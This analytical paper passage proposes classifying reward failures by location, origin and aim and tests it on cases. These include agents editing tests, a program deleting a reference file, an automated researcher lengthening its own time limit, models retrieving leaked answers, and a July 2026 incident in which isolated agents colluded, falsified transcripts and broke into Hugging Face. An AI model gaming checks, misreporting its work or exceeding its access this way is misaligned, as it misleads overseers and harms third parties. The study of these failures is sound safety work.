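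In the coding agent's case, the three-list tests are an insufficiency of specification, while the judge's tendency to overrate flattering answers is a performance insufficiency, since its instructions may be good. "Specification gaming" covers both. Writable test files fit neither description well and look more like a security problem, which the car industry handles under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The division between inadequate functions and security attacks is therefore close to the one between gaming and tampering.

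Triggering conditions are harder to list for an agent than for a car, because an agent can find an evaluator's weaknesses by trial and error, whereas a condition such as low sun doesn't result from a search for the camera's weaknesses. For CoastRunners, the triggering condition includes both the lagoon with its reappearing targets and an agent that explores enough to discover it. A more capable agent could turn a feature that had been harmless for years into a triggering condition.

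### Existing lists of AI failure modes

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) concluded that machine learning has its own faults, for instance in the training data or the learning algorithm, but that these all lead to the same failure mode as ordinary software, an incorrect output for some input. One of their examples is a self-driving car that avoids a penalty by exploiting weaknesses in its sensors so that it can't "see" how close it is to other cars. They call this gaming the reward function and hold that engineers can trace it to a fault and handle it under the existing standard.

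Salay and colleagues are right that, at the level of the car's software, nothing distinguishes this failure from any other wrong output. But that level is too high to separate the four terms, because a failure described by any of them could produce a wrong output. One level lower, it matters whether the car drives where its sensors happen to be weak or interferes with them. Salay and colleagues also recognised hazards that involve no malfunction, such as a driver who trusts the automation too much and stops paying attention, and recommended broadening the standard's definition of a hazard to include them.

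*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft and Harvard, lists eleven intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and six unintentional ones. Reward hacking comes first among the unintentional failures. The paper defines it as a mismatch between the stated reward and the true one, and uses a catalogue of specification gaming as the example. It has no entries for reward tampering or wireheading.

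An agent that edits its own tests fits awkwardly into this scheme because it subverts the evaluator much as an attacker would, but no outside attacker is involved. Siva Kumar and colleagues also record, for intentional failures only, whether the attacker violates the usual limits on access. Asking the same about reward hacking would help to distinguish an agent that breaks into a test folder from one that exploits weak tests, though it would miss an agent that edits the tests with permission.

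The most detailed proposal is the AI-FMEA in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026). It sorts failures into four levels: technical components, the operational loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and networks and governance. A table lists twelve failure modes with their causes, warning signs and controls. Pan, Hong and Xie allow that harm can occur even when no component fails. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. On the problem of ageing scores, they hold that evidence about reliability expires when the model, its data or its tools change.

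None of the twelve failure modes is specification gaming, reward hacking, reward tampering or wireheading. The coding agent that edits its test files would fit under "unsafe actions", where excess permissions are a typical cause and restricting them is a control. The agent that recognises three lists has no obvious place, because it stays within its permissions and the fault is in the tests. A team could add a row for an evaluator that accepts bad work, and list weak tests, a judge that is easily misled and an answer key the agent can read as separate causes.

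## A classification by mechanism

Each of the four terms runs together where a fault was, how it got there and what the agent wanted. An engineer can keep these apart by making three entries for every failure:

- Location: which link was wrong? The choices are the written objective, the task environment, the measurement, the evaluator and the recorded reward.
- Origin: was that link already wrong when the agent acted, or did the agent make it wrong?
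- Aim: was the agent after a score stated in its task, or after reward for its own sake, or does the behaviour make sense without any aim? If nobody has tested this, the entry is "unknown".

This scheme is a new proposal that combines published ideas. The links come mainly from Everitt and colleagues' account of the reward process, the entry for origin draws on dependability engineering, and the entry for aim reflects the dispute over wireheading. The scheme omits the two ends of the chain, the intended task and the update of the agent, because none of the four names fits a mistake in either.

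Location and origin together give ten pairs, and the cleaning robot could supply an example of each.

| Link | Already wrong | Made wrong by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written objective | The objective asks only for no visible dirt, and the robot sweeps dirt under the rug. | The objective forbids using the rug, and the robot deletes that line from the designer's file. |
| Task environment | The heating duct has a loose cover, and the robot pushes dirt down it. | The robot pries off a sound cover and pushes dirt down the duct. |
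| Measurement | A scratch on the lens hides one corner, and the robot sweeps the dirt there. | The robot shoves a chair in front of the lens. |
| Evaluator | The speck counter cannot see beige dust, and the robot leaves it. | The robot rewrites the counter to report zero specks. |
| Recorded reward | The score file drops minus signs, and the robot learns to make a mess. | The robot writes a perfect score into the file. |

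### Rules for the three entries

To find the location, start from the recorded reward and work back towards the task:

1. Does the recorded reward match the score that the evaluator computed? If not, the recorded reward is wrong.
2. Does that score follow from the information the evaluator received, judged by the written objective? If not, the evaluator is wrong.
3. Was the information true? If not, the measurement is wrong.
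4. Would the trick have worked in the environment as its builders described it? If not, the environment is wrong.
5. If all these checks come out well, the written objective is wrong, because it gives credit for something nobody wanted.

The CoastRunners boat passes the first four checks because the game worked as its makers intended and counted the points correctly. The fault was therefore in the written objective. The simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground fails the fourth check because it relied on a bug in the simulator.

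To find the origin of an error, we can imagine restoring the link to its state before the agent's first action and giving it the same work. If it would still give undeserved credit, it was already wrong. The original speck counter would still miss beige dust, but it would not report zero specks for a floor covered in black dirt, so that error arose later. A measuring device's state includes the conditions its designers relied on, such as a clear view, so the robot with the chair has made the measurement wrong. Comparing with the earlier state works better than scoring the behaviour again afterwards, which would miss the chair if the robot had moved it back.

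The comparison also helps with models that grade themselves, where agent and evaluator are the same network. An experimenter could save a copy of the model before training and have it grade the trained model's answers. If the old copy gives the same inflated grades, the evaluator was already wrong before training, but if it gives lower grades, training has changed the evaluator.

An unlocked file is a vulnerability rather than a wrong link, because nobody gets an undeserved score until somebody edits it. It is still worth noting beside the entry.

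The entry for aim needs the strictest rule because it is the easiest to fill in by guessing. "None needed" applies if trial and error could have produced the behaviour in a system with no concept of its score. "A stated task score" applies if the agent knew about the score and changing its beliefs about the score changes what it does. "Reward for its own sake" requires further evidence that the agent still chooses the reward when doing so conflicts with the task and brings no other advantage, such as avoiding modification.

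### Hard cases

The entries should describe the failure, not the later repair. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek on a plane without edges. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues say they could easily have classified the case as a faulty reward, but they classified it as a faulty environment because the repair changed both. Under the rule proposed here, if the researchers had meant the play area to have limits, the missing edge was a fault in the environment, and it would still have been one if they had added only the penalty.

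This does not conflict with the repair test, which separates causes by what would remove them. Applying that test means working out what each possible change would do, while the historical repair is just the change somebody happened to choose, perhaps because it was easy to make.

If a failure involved several faults, the record should list them in the order they contributed. Suppose the coding agent reads the expected outputs from an exposed answer key, prints them to pass the tests, and then raises its score further by editing the score record. The entry would be "evaluator, already wrong; then recorded reward, made wrong". *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses a similar rule for agents that work with software tools. It records every category a run triggers and picks a primary one by a fixed order of precedence. A primary category makes counting easier, but a sequence is more useful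 for repair, because fixing only the primary fault could leave the others in place.

Real incidents often involve several faults too. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, labelled 41 publicly reported incidents and found an average of 3.78 technical causes in each. They marked slightly more than half of the labels as "potential" rather than "known".

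But a failure can depend on several conditions and still have only one fault. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, an agent playing *Pokémon Red* received reward for seeing unfamiliar screens. It stayed in the first town to watch the animated water and flowers. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to the novelty reward, the animations and the agent's use of raw pixels as input. The animations worked as the game's makers intended and the screens really were new, so the only entry for this case is "written objective, already wrong".

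The entry for a model's aim should stay "unknown" until the aim has been tested, even if one explanation seems likely. An engineer who writes "reward for its own sake" because a model cheated is assuming the aim without testing it.

### Where the four terms fall

How many pairs a term covers depends on who uses it. Krakovna and colleagues count tampering as a problem within specification gaming, so their term covers all ten pairs. Thaman treats specification gaming as the broader phenomenon and uses "reward hacking" to emphasise exploits that target "a reward or measurement mechanism".

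| Term | Location | Origin | Aim | Pairs covered, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming, broad use | Any | Either | Any | 10 |
| Specification gaming, narrow use | Any | Already wrong | Any | 5 |
| Reward hacking, broad use | Any | Either | Any | 10 |
| Reward hacking, Thaman's emphasis | Measurement, evaluator or recorded reward | Either | Any | 6 |
| Reward tampering | Measurement, evaluator or recorded reward | Made wrong | Any | 3, or 4 if changing the written objective counts |
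| Wireheading, widest use by location | The same as for reward tampering | Made wrong | Any | 3 or 4 |
| Wireheading, narrowest use by location | Recorded reward | Made wrong | Any | 1 |
| Wireheading as a desire | Unspecified | Unspecified | Reward for its own sake | No particular pair |

Some combinations have no name of their own. If the robot pries off an intact duct cover, it has altered the environment but not the reward process, so only the broad terms apply. A score file that drops minus signs falls under narrow specification gaming, but an engineer guided by that name would look for the fault in the specification, which is fine. The existing terms also don't distinguish deliberate tampering from accidental tampering. "Reward tampering" covers both a random search that happens to overwrite the score file and an agent that breaks into the file to get the points.

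The scheme classifies only failures, so it leaves out a robot that pursues nothing but points and has so far earned them the way its designers intended.

Some writers also use the terms to mark when a failure happens. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use "reward hacking" for models that learn to exploit a misspecified reward in training, and "specification gaming" for models that exploit a flawed task in deployment. A weak set of tests can cause a failure in either period, and the classification would give it the same location and origin both times. The period should therefore be recorded separately, to show whether the developers also need to retrain the model.

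### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a metric M can break the relationship between M and a goal G.

- Regressional: the metric is the goal plus noise, M = G + ε, so choosing a high M also chooses a high ε. If G and ε are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, an option with a score of 10 has an expected true value of only 5.
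- Extremal: the relationship held in ordinary conditions but fails at the extremes. A wind gauge, for example, might read too low in winds beyond its design limits.
- Causal: an intervention changes the relationship. A teacher who alters grades raises the metric without teaching anybody anything.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the metric. In a perhaps legendary story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

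Vika (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, maps specification gaming onto the extremal variant and tampering onto the causal one. In tampering, the true objective U* normally influences the proxy U, but the agent changes some other variable W that also influences U:

U* → U ← W.

W might be the settings of the reward function, the human feedback or the way observations reach the agent. This classification resembles the division by origin, since the gaming agent over-optimizes an existing proxy and the tampering agent interferes with it.

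The match is imperfect, though, because the diagram fits some gaming as well as tampering, unless W has to be part of the reward process. The cobra breeders also changed a variable that raised the count without serving the goal, but the officials counted the dead snakes correctly, and the scheme classifies this case as "written objective, already wrong". The boat's collisions with targets in the lagoon likewise raised its points without any progress in the race.

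The adversarial variant causes more trouble because it depends on whose goals the agent has. Manheim and Garrabrant's teacher is an example of causal Goodhart only if the teacher is also the person trying to improve the school. A trained agent could be acting for its designer or pursuing its own goals, so the same edit to a test file could be causal or adversarial. The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes the taxonomy for defining the other variants statistically but the adversarial one in terms of agents. It also tentatively classes wireheading as adversarial. Vika thinks adversarial effects can occur at almost any point between the ideal objective and its implementation. Both difficulties go away if the classification lists the agent's aim separately.

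The variants can also be hard to tell apart in data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Choosing the highest-scoring answers then gives longer answers that are no better. This is causal Goodhart, but the researchers expected it to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. An engineer has to inspect the reward process as well as the scores to find the location and origin of the failure.

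### Other ways to divide the failures

Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from loosely constrained environments, but call the boundary between these groups "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and constraints specify a task together. The scheme's fourth check draws a definite boundary, but only if someone can say how the environment was supposed to work.

Their division also groups together failures that occur in different places. They classify both the gripper that seemed to hold an object and the CoastRunners boat as cases of flawed rewards. A better view of the scene solved the gripper problem, but better measurement would not have helped with the boat, because its points were already accurate.

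*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides the failures by whether the model exploits superficial features such as length, shortcuts that replace real reasoning, the evaluator, or the surrounding environment. The last group includes rewriting tests, tampering with rewards and choosing a deceptive camera angle. An engineer would fix these in different places, and choosing a deceptive angle may leave every part of the system unchanged.

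Shihab and colleagues offer a longer list, with six categories:

- specification gaming, which satisfies the literal reward but violates its intent
- reward tampering, which manipulates the reward signal or its computation
- proxy optimisation, which pursues a metric that correlates poorly with the true objective
- objective misalignment, which is a systematic departure from the intended behaviour
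- exploitation patterns, which use bugs or edge cases in the environment
- wireheading, which modifies the agent's own reward processing or perception

These categories are based on different criteria, so a single behaviour can fit several of them. Specification gaming and objective misalignment describe a result, proxy optimisation describes the quality of a metric, and exploitation patterns describe a location. Shihab and colleagues use boats circling for checkpoints as an example of specification gaming. The CoastRunners boat also fits proxy optimisation, because it pursued a poor proxy, and objective misalignment, because it ignored the objective of the game, which is one of their examples of that category.

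They nevertheless report a share of cases for each category, as if every case belonged to a single category. Of the hacking cases that experts identified, 39.8% were specification gaming, 31.2% proxy optimisation and 18.7% objective misalignment. In a larger set without expert labels, 18.3% of episodes were flagged by only one or two of their six detectors, and they found that these episodes often "did not fit neatly into single categories". The tampering category also covers failures with different origins, because its examples include both modifying the code that computes the reward and exploiting bugs that were already there.

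Later lists keep some of this overlap. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven datasets under six new headings. It counts modifying a test as evaluation gaming, patching the program that runs the tests as environment exploitation, and overwriting a grading function as reward tampering, although in all three the agent corrupts the evaluator. Evaluation gaming also includes hard-coding the expected answers, which exploits a weakness the evaluator already had.

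Their results give some reason to keep the headings apart. When six language models tried to detect reward hacking, the four stronger models with complete results by category correctly judged 98% to 100% of the tampering examples, but only 54% to 72% of the environment exploitation examples. If overwriting a grading function is easier to notice than patching a test runner, the two might deserve separate names under the prediction test. But there were at most 43 examples of environment exploitation. The datasets also differed in length, type of task and use of tools, any of which could explain the gap.

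### Objections and replies

Somebody still has to decide where the environment ends and the evaluator begins, so a critic could say that the scheme only moves the disagreement. It helps to adopt the convention that anything used to calculate the score belongs to the evaluator, except information about the agent's work, which belongs to the measurement. An answer key is then part of the evaluator wherever the developers store it, and so are the instructions that a language-model judge reads from a file.

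The convention can't settle every case. If the evaluator's code is the only statement of the objective, its scores always follow from the objective, so the second check never fails. The entry should then be "written objective or evaluator". The ambiguity matters little when the repair is the same either way, as it was for the Minecraft detector.

#### How finely to divide events

The entry for origin can change if an engineer divides the events differently. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle in the computer game *NetHack*. The agent ate a monster that causes hallucinations, then collected its reward when another monster took on the Oracle's appearance. If the evaluator's task was to recognise the Oracle, it was already wrong, because it had always accepted anything that looked like the Oracle. But appearances in the game were reliable until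 the agent hallucinated, so the agent also made the measurement wrong.

Both descriptions are true, and the rule about sequences lets the engineer record both. Recording both helps little here, because a reward function that checked the monster's real identity would deal with either fault. It matters more if the agent's change outlasts the run, because someone then has to undo it.

Manheim and Garrabrant have a related doubt. They note that an agent exploiting someone else's metric could either select among existing possibilities or alter the causal structure, but they find it "unclear that this difference is critical" to the dynamics they study. The difference may well not affect how far the metric drifts from the goal, but an engineer repairing the system still needs to know whether anything in it has changed.

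#### Aims are hard to observe

Most entries for aim will probably be "unknown". A model's written reasoning can be evidence of its aim, and Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the reward hacking episodes. But a model can describe a cheat as ordinary work in its rationale. One model that had invented its results described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

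A model's stated reasoning can also contradict its action. In a test described in *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment of its abilities. After seven of its designs failed, it wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work, then opened the colleague's file in its next action. Anyone who classified the run by its stated intention would have labelled it honest.

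Location and origin are easier to establish than the agent's aim, because computers can log which files an agent reads and changes. Thaman's benchmark uses such logs to flag exploits automatically, and a manual check of 50 flagged runs confirmed 47 of the labels. An engineer can therefore repair a link without knowing the aim, but can't predict whether the agent will look for another route once the first one is closed.

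#### Too many cells

Ten pairs and four possible entries for aim make forty cells, which may be too many for practical use, though longer lists exist. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) expanded Shihab and colleagues' six categories into 54 for programming tasks. Three software engineers labelled example conversations, and their agreement on the type of hack was 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but a language model given the list of categories had written the examples, so they were probably easier to sort than real incidents. Even so, about 39% of the examples contained more than one type of hack.

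A user of the scheme has to learn only eleven labels (five locations, two origins and four entries for aim), which combine into forty cells. The user can answer each question without the others. Compiling statistics is harder, because a few hundred cases spread over forty cells would leave many nearly empty. A study of that size could report totals for location and origin separately, and use the full entries only to look up how engineers repaired similar failures.

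## The classification tested on recorded cases

Two public collections of AI failures provide cases for testing the classification. Victoria Krakovna compiled the older one in 2018 by merging several lists into a spreadsheet. Anyone can submit a case, and Krakovna keeps those that fit the definition of specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 examples in April 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet saved in April 2024, has 62. Most entries describe the case in a sentence or two and cite the original source. None of those sources is more recent than 2021, so the copy has no cases involving language-model agents.

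For the other collection, *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues asked researchers for stories about AI that had surprised its creators. Of its 26 accounts, 16 are new and 10 come from interviews, papers and posts that were already public. The accounts are longer than the spreadsheet's entries, and many explain how the researchers discovered a trick and what they did about it. Some are about successes, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. Six cases appear in both collections.

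Both collections favour surprising and amusing cases, and neither can include a trick that nobody noticed. They can show whether the classification works on real failures, but not how common each kind is.

### Fourteen cases

A case was eligible only if someone had worked out how the trick earned its score. This excluded an agent that found a bug worth almost a million points in the video game Qbert, because the researchers never learned why it worked. It also excluded an algorithm that had to set fair physical challenges for two learning agents. The algorithm appeared to recognise the agents and set harder challenges for one of them, but the researchers did not establish how.

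Eight of the fourteen cases were chosen from the two collections because each seemed to fit a different pair of location and origin well. Neither collection had an example of the remaining two pairs, in which a system rewrites its written objective or its recorded reward. The other six cases looked difficult to classify. Three come from the collections, and three involve recent language-model agents. The sample leaves out the CoastRunners boat and the flipped Lego block because their classification is not in doubt.

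| Case | Location and origin | Aim | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repair tool makes a sorting program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. | Written objective or evaluator, already wrong | None needed | Clean |
| StarCraft agents leave the field, and the game's built-in AI fights for them. | Task environment, already wrong | None needed | Clean |
| An automated researcher extends its own time limit. | Task environment, made wrong | Unknown | Clean |
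| A robot vacuum cleaner drives backwards because it has no bumper sensors at the back. | Measurement, already wrong | None needed | Clean |
| A program falsely lists itself as the author of valuable items. | Measurement, made wrong | None needed | Clean |
| A puzzle writer adds comments that mislead the model labelling its puzzles. | Evaluator, already wrong | None needed | Clean |
| A repair tool's program deletes the reference output. | Evaluator, made wrong | None needed | Clean |
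| A bug reverses the sign of a text generator's reward, and it learns to write obscene text. | Recorded reward, already wrong | None needed | Clean |
| A NetHack agent hallucinates its goal into view. | Measurement, made wrong; then evaluator, already wrong | None needed | Two entries |
| A robotic claw hovers between the camera and an object. | Measurement, origin undecided | None needed | Undecided |
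| A circuit picks up radio waves instead of producing its own signal. | Task environment, already wrong; then measurement, already wrong | None needed | Two entries |
| A program returns an object that counts as equal to anything. | Evaluator, already wrong | Unknown | Clean |
| A model finds and decodes a benchmark's answers online. | Location undecided, already wrong | Unknown | Undecided |
| Agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation obtain answers improperly and falsify transcripts. | Evaluator, already wrong; then measurement, made wrong | A stated task score, for most agents | Two entries |

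Nine cases fit cleanly into one pair, three need two entries, and two remain undecided. These counts make the classification look better than it is, because eight of the nine clean cases were chosen for their fit. Only one of the six difficult cases fits cleanly. One reader coded the cases, and another might code some differently.

On the narrowest definition by location, "wireheading" means rewriting the recorded reward, and neither collection has an unplanned case of this. Agents have changed their own reward signal in experiments that gave them the opportunity.

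### When the repair changes a different link

The StarCraft agents that ran off the field are a useful test because Dharna and colleagues say a different repair would have moved the case to another of their categories. Jakob Foerster told them that the researchers saw the rewards rising and thought the agents were learning to win battles. The researchers discovered that the agents were running off the field only when they looked at the agents' behavior.

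The recorded reward matched the score, the score followed from the result of the battle, and the agents' side did win. But the trick would not have worked in the environment the researchers intended, where learned agents controlled their units throughout the battle. The entry is therefore "task environment, already wrong". The entry would be the same if the researchers had left the boundary alone and penalised the agents for crossing it.

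This depends on knowing what the researchers intended. If they had described the handover to the built-in AI as a normal feature of the benchmark, the fault would have been in the written objective, which credited the agents with victories they had not won.

In another case from Dharna and colleagues, a learned controller kept the plasma in a fusion reactor stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It used magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. The fault was in the written objective, which rewarded stability but left out strain. The team took the coils away from the controller and retrained it, rather than changing the reward to account for strain.

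The puzzle writer is part of ACES, a system in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels them with the skills they require, in order to collect puzzles for every combination of ten skills. In an experiment that started with only three puzzles, the writer began adding comments claiming that a simple script required skills such as tree traversal, and the labelling model copied the claims. The labelling model could have judged the puzzle from its code, so the evaluator was already wrong. The researchers removed the comments from the code shown to the evaluator and left the evaluator itself unchanged.

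Classifying the reactor and the puzzle writer by their repairs would put both in the wrong place and would be a poor guide to future failures. For example, a misleading variable name might cause the labelling model to err just as easily, and removing the comments would not prevent that.

The AI Scientist, the automated researcher in the table, is a rarer kind of case because it changed its environment. It writes and runs its own experiments, which its developers limited to two hours each. When an experiment ran out of time, the system edited its code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster. Only the broad terms apply, as with the robot that pries off a sound duct cover, because the time limit does not measure or score anything.

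### Tampering without an aim

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolutionary search. It makes many small changes to a program, keeps the versions that score best, and repeats the process. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes two of its tricks:

- The tool had to repair a sorting program, and the test was whether the program's output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which is in order because it has nothing in it.
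- The test compared a program's output with a file that contained the correct output. The repaired program deleted the file and produced no output, and the test treated the two as matching.

The sorting test was already wrong because it would always have accepted an empty list. The comparison, however, would have rejected an empty output if the file had still been there, so the program made the evaluator wrong by deleting part of it.

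The comparison did not reject a missing file, but under the rules that flaw is only a vulnerability, like the program's permission to delete the file. One could argue that the flaw means this test was already wrong too, since deleting the file would otherwise have gained nothing.

The deletion is reward tampering under any definition based on what happens to the evaluator. A definition that required an intention to tamper would exclude it, because an evolved program has no concept of a score and the search that produced it only compared numbers. An engineer would have to restore the file under either definition.

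The GenProg case also weakens the idea that tampering requires more ability than gaming. Its source dates from 2013, eight years before Everitt and colleagues judged that most agents were not yet capable of serious tampering. A random search with no understanding of files could stumble on the one short command that deletes a file, but it is unlikely to find all the steps needed to write to a protected score record. The ability required seems to depend more on the length and difficulty of the route than on whether it leads through the evaluator.

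An even older case is Eurisko, whose source dates from 1984. Its score depended on information about who had made each item, and it gained points by falsely inserting its name as the author of high-value items.

A single system can also produce failures of both origins. FunSearch wrote programs that changed the correct answer stored in memory, and it also wrote programs that exploited flaws in the evaluator without changing it. Alex Novikov told Dharna and colleagues that some of these returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, and others returned lists of identical numbers that the code handled badly. A developer who protected the memory would still have had to fix the scoring code.

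### Misleading pictures

The NetHack agent had to find a character called the Oracle, who is between the fourth and ninth levels of a dungeon. Previous methods often failed to reach the Oracle. This agent appeared to succeed 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate, until the researchers examined how it played.

The agent spent its time on the first level looking for a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. During a hallucination, every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance, and one of them often came to look like the Oracle.

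The case has two entries because the agent both gamed a weak detector, which had always accepted anything that looked like the Oracle, and distorted a screen that had been accurate until the agent ate the mold. Everitt and colleagues' definition of input tampering can't be used to choose between the two, because the designers of the task probably never considered whether hallucinations were within the screen's intended range. The measurement is listed first because the agent had to distort the screen before it could exploit the weak detector.

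The robotic claw is harder to classify. People trained it by watching pairs of short video clips and choosing the clip in which the claw seemed closer to grasping the object. They judged by what they saw, but the clips were misleading, so the fault was in the measurement. The rule for origin, however, does not work in this case.

The rule is to restore the measurement to its earlier state and apply it to the same work. For the claw, the result depends on what counts as the work and what counts as the measurement. If the claw's position is part of its work, the restored camera films the same misleading scene, so the measurement was already wrong. If a clear line of sight is part of the camera's state, restoring the camera means moving the claw, so the claw made the measurement wrong. The rule works for a robot that shoves a chair in front of a lens because the chair is not part of the robot's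 work, whereas the claw can't do its work without being in the camera's view.

One possible test is whether an honest but failed attempt could have produced the same picture. A claw that reached for the object and stopped short would look much the same from that angle, which suggests that the single viewpoint was already inadequate. But an honest robot could also knock a chair in front of a lens by accident, so this test would put the chair in the wrong category, and the origin stays undecided.

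The claw's aim is easier to classify. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the claw as pretending to grasp the object in order "to trick the human evaluator", but training can produce this behavior without any such aim. The claw began by moving at random, people preferred clips in which it seemed to hold the object, and training made the movements in those clips more common.

### A circuit that became a radio

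In a 2002 experiment, Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal. They deliberately left out capacitors, which normally regulate the rhythm. According to Dharna and colleagues, a circuit earned credit for producing any signal, for matching a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second, and for keeping that frequency steady.

One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It had become a radio receiver. Tracks on the circuit board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified radio waves from nearby computers.

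The test sampled each signal for only two milliseconds, long enough for a 25,000-cycle oscillator to complete 50 cycles. Some of the radio signals were stable for that long, so the evaluation wrongly indicated that the output was steady. The circuit also relied on radio waves that were not part of the experiment the researchers had planned. A longer sample would have exposed the fluctuations, and shielding the circuit would have kept out the waves. The case therefore has two entries, one for the environment and one for the measurement.

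A longer sample might not have been enough on its own, because a nearby machine could emit a steadier signal. With shielding alone, the test could still have counted some other briefly stable noise as an oscillation. This is a reason to record both faults, even though correcting either one would probably have stopped this particular circuit.

The check on the environment, which tests whether the trick would have worked in the environment as its builders described it, had to be adapted for this case. A simulator usually has a manual, or at least code that somebody wrote with a purpose, but nobody writes a full description of a laboratory, including the computers on the next bench. The check therefore becomes a guess about what the researchers would have said if asked.

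Another evolved circuit in *Specification Gaming Examples* shows why the first step should be to establish that the credit was undeserved. One of the circuit's logic gates was not connected to anything, yet the circuit did not work without it. Its designer surely had not expected this, so the circuit fails the check on the environment as clearly as the radio does. But the circuit did its job, so the credit was deserved, and the environment needed repair only if someone wanted the design to work on other hardware.

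### Language models and their tests

Tests often compare what a program returns with the correct answer. In Python, an object can define what counts as equal to it. A model that can't solve a problem can therefore write a program that returns an object defined as equal to everything, and the program will pass every such test.

This looks like tampering, because the comparison uses code the model wrote. By convention, anything used to calculate the score belongs to the evaluator, except information about the agent's work. The object is the agent's work and also helps to calculate the score, so the convention supports both including it in the evaluator and excluding it.

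The rule for origin decides this case. The model has not changed the tests, and the same program would pass a fresh copy of them. The evaluator was already flawed because it let the submitted program control the result of the comparison. The developers can fix this by checking that the program has returned an ordinary number or list before comparing that output with the answer, and they have nothing to restore.

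A similar cheat can have a different origin. Rogero quotes the reasoning of an OpenAI model that decided during training to cheat on a programming task: "We can circumvent verify to always return true." If "verify" was a function the model had to write, the model submitted bad work and the tests were too weak to detect it. If "verify" was part of the tests, the model corrupted the evaluator. The model's reasoning could be the same in both cases, so an engineer would have to check which file the model changed.

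Cases involving leaked answers are harder to classify. Rogero describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult questions that a model answers by searching the web. The model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the encoded answers online and tried to decode them. It succeeded twice and failed sixteen times. Rogero also reports that the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming tasks. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

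The rules for location depend on finding a false score, but here the score is correct for the work submitted, since the BrowseComp answer is right and the repaired program works. It would be false to conclude that the model could have produced them by itself. That might not matter to a user who only wanted a bug fixed, but someone who wanted to measure the model's ability has learned very little.

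For BrowseComp, the check on the environment would probably fail, since the benchmark's builders presumably expected the answers to stay hidden. But the convention counts an answer key as part of the evaluator wherever it is stored. These two parts of the scheme contradict each other, so the location is undecided. One remedy would be to also ask whether everything in the evaluator that needed to stay secret did. That would make BrowseComp a case of "evaluator, already wrong", and would direct the engineer to the leaked answers.

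### The July 2026 incident

The largest case comes from OpenAI's tests of several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a string called a flag as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, worked together to cheat, and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

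Two accounts appeared on August 26. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI and mostly covers July 7 to 13. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers a longer period. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. METR also warns that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and that its data did not capture all the activity.

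The incident was not one failure, and its parts need separate treatment.

#### Flags and transcripts

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without completing the tasks. The published version of the benchmark also checks whether an agent used the specified weakness, but OpenAI's version did not, so it would have accepted a flag obtained some other way. This part of the case is therefore classified as "evaluator, already wrong".

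The agents didn't know the check was missing. They expected the grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to make their records look legitimate. METR groups their plans into replacing the target software with an easier version, tampering with transcripts and logs, and tampering with the grading itself. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained passages that agents had successfully falsified, all on a small scale.

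The false transcripts fit the entry "measurement, made wrong" only loosely, because the measurement is the information that the evaluator receives, and OpenAI's grader did not use the transcripts to check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI says the agents' efforts brought "no improvement on evaluation score". Strictly, a false transcript that affects no score isn't a failure of the reward process.

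The scheme should include this case, because the same falsification could have worked against a grader that made the check. It therefore needs a way to mark attempts that had no effect. Otherwise, it would treat two identical acts differently because of a detail of the grader that the agent didn't know.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious part of the incident, but it falls outside this classification of reward failures because it did not alter the objective, task environment, measurement, evaluator or recorded reward of the agents' own tasks. OpenAI reports that the agents obtained limited private data and that some copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The break-in is closer to what Amodei and colleagues called a negative side effect, harm that a system causes while pursuing its goal.

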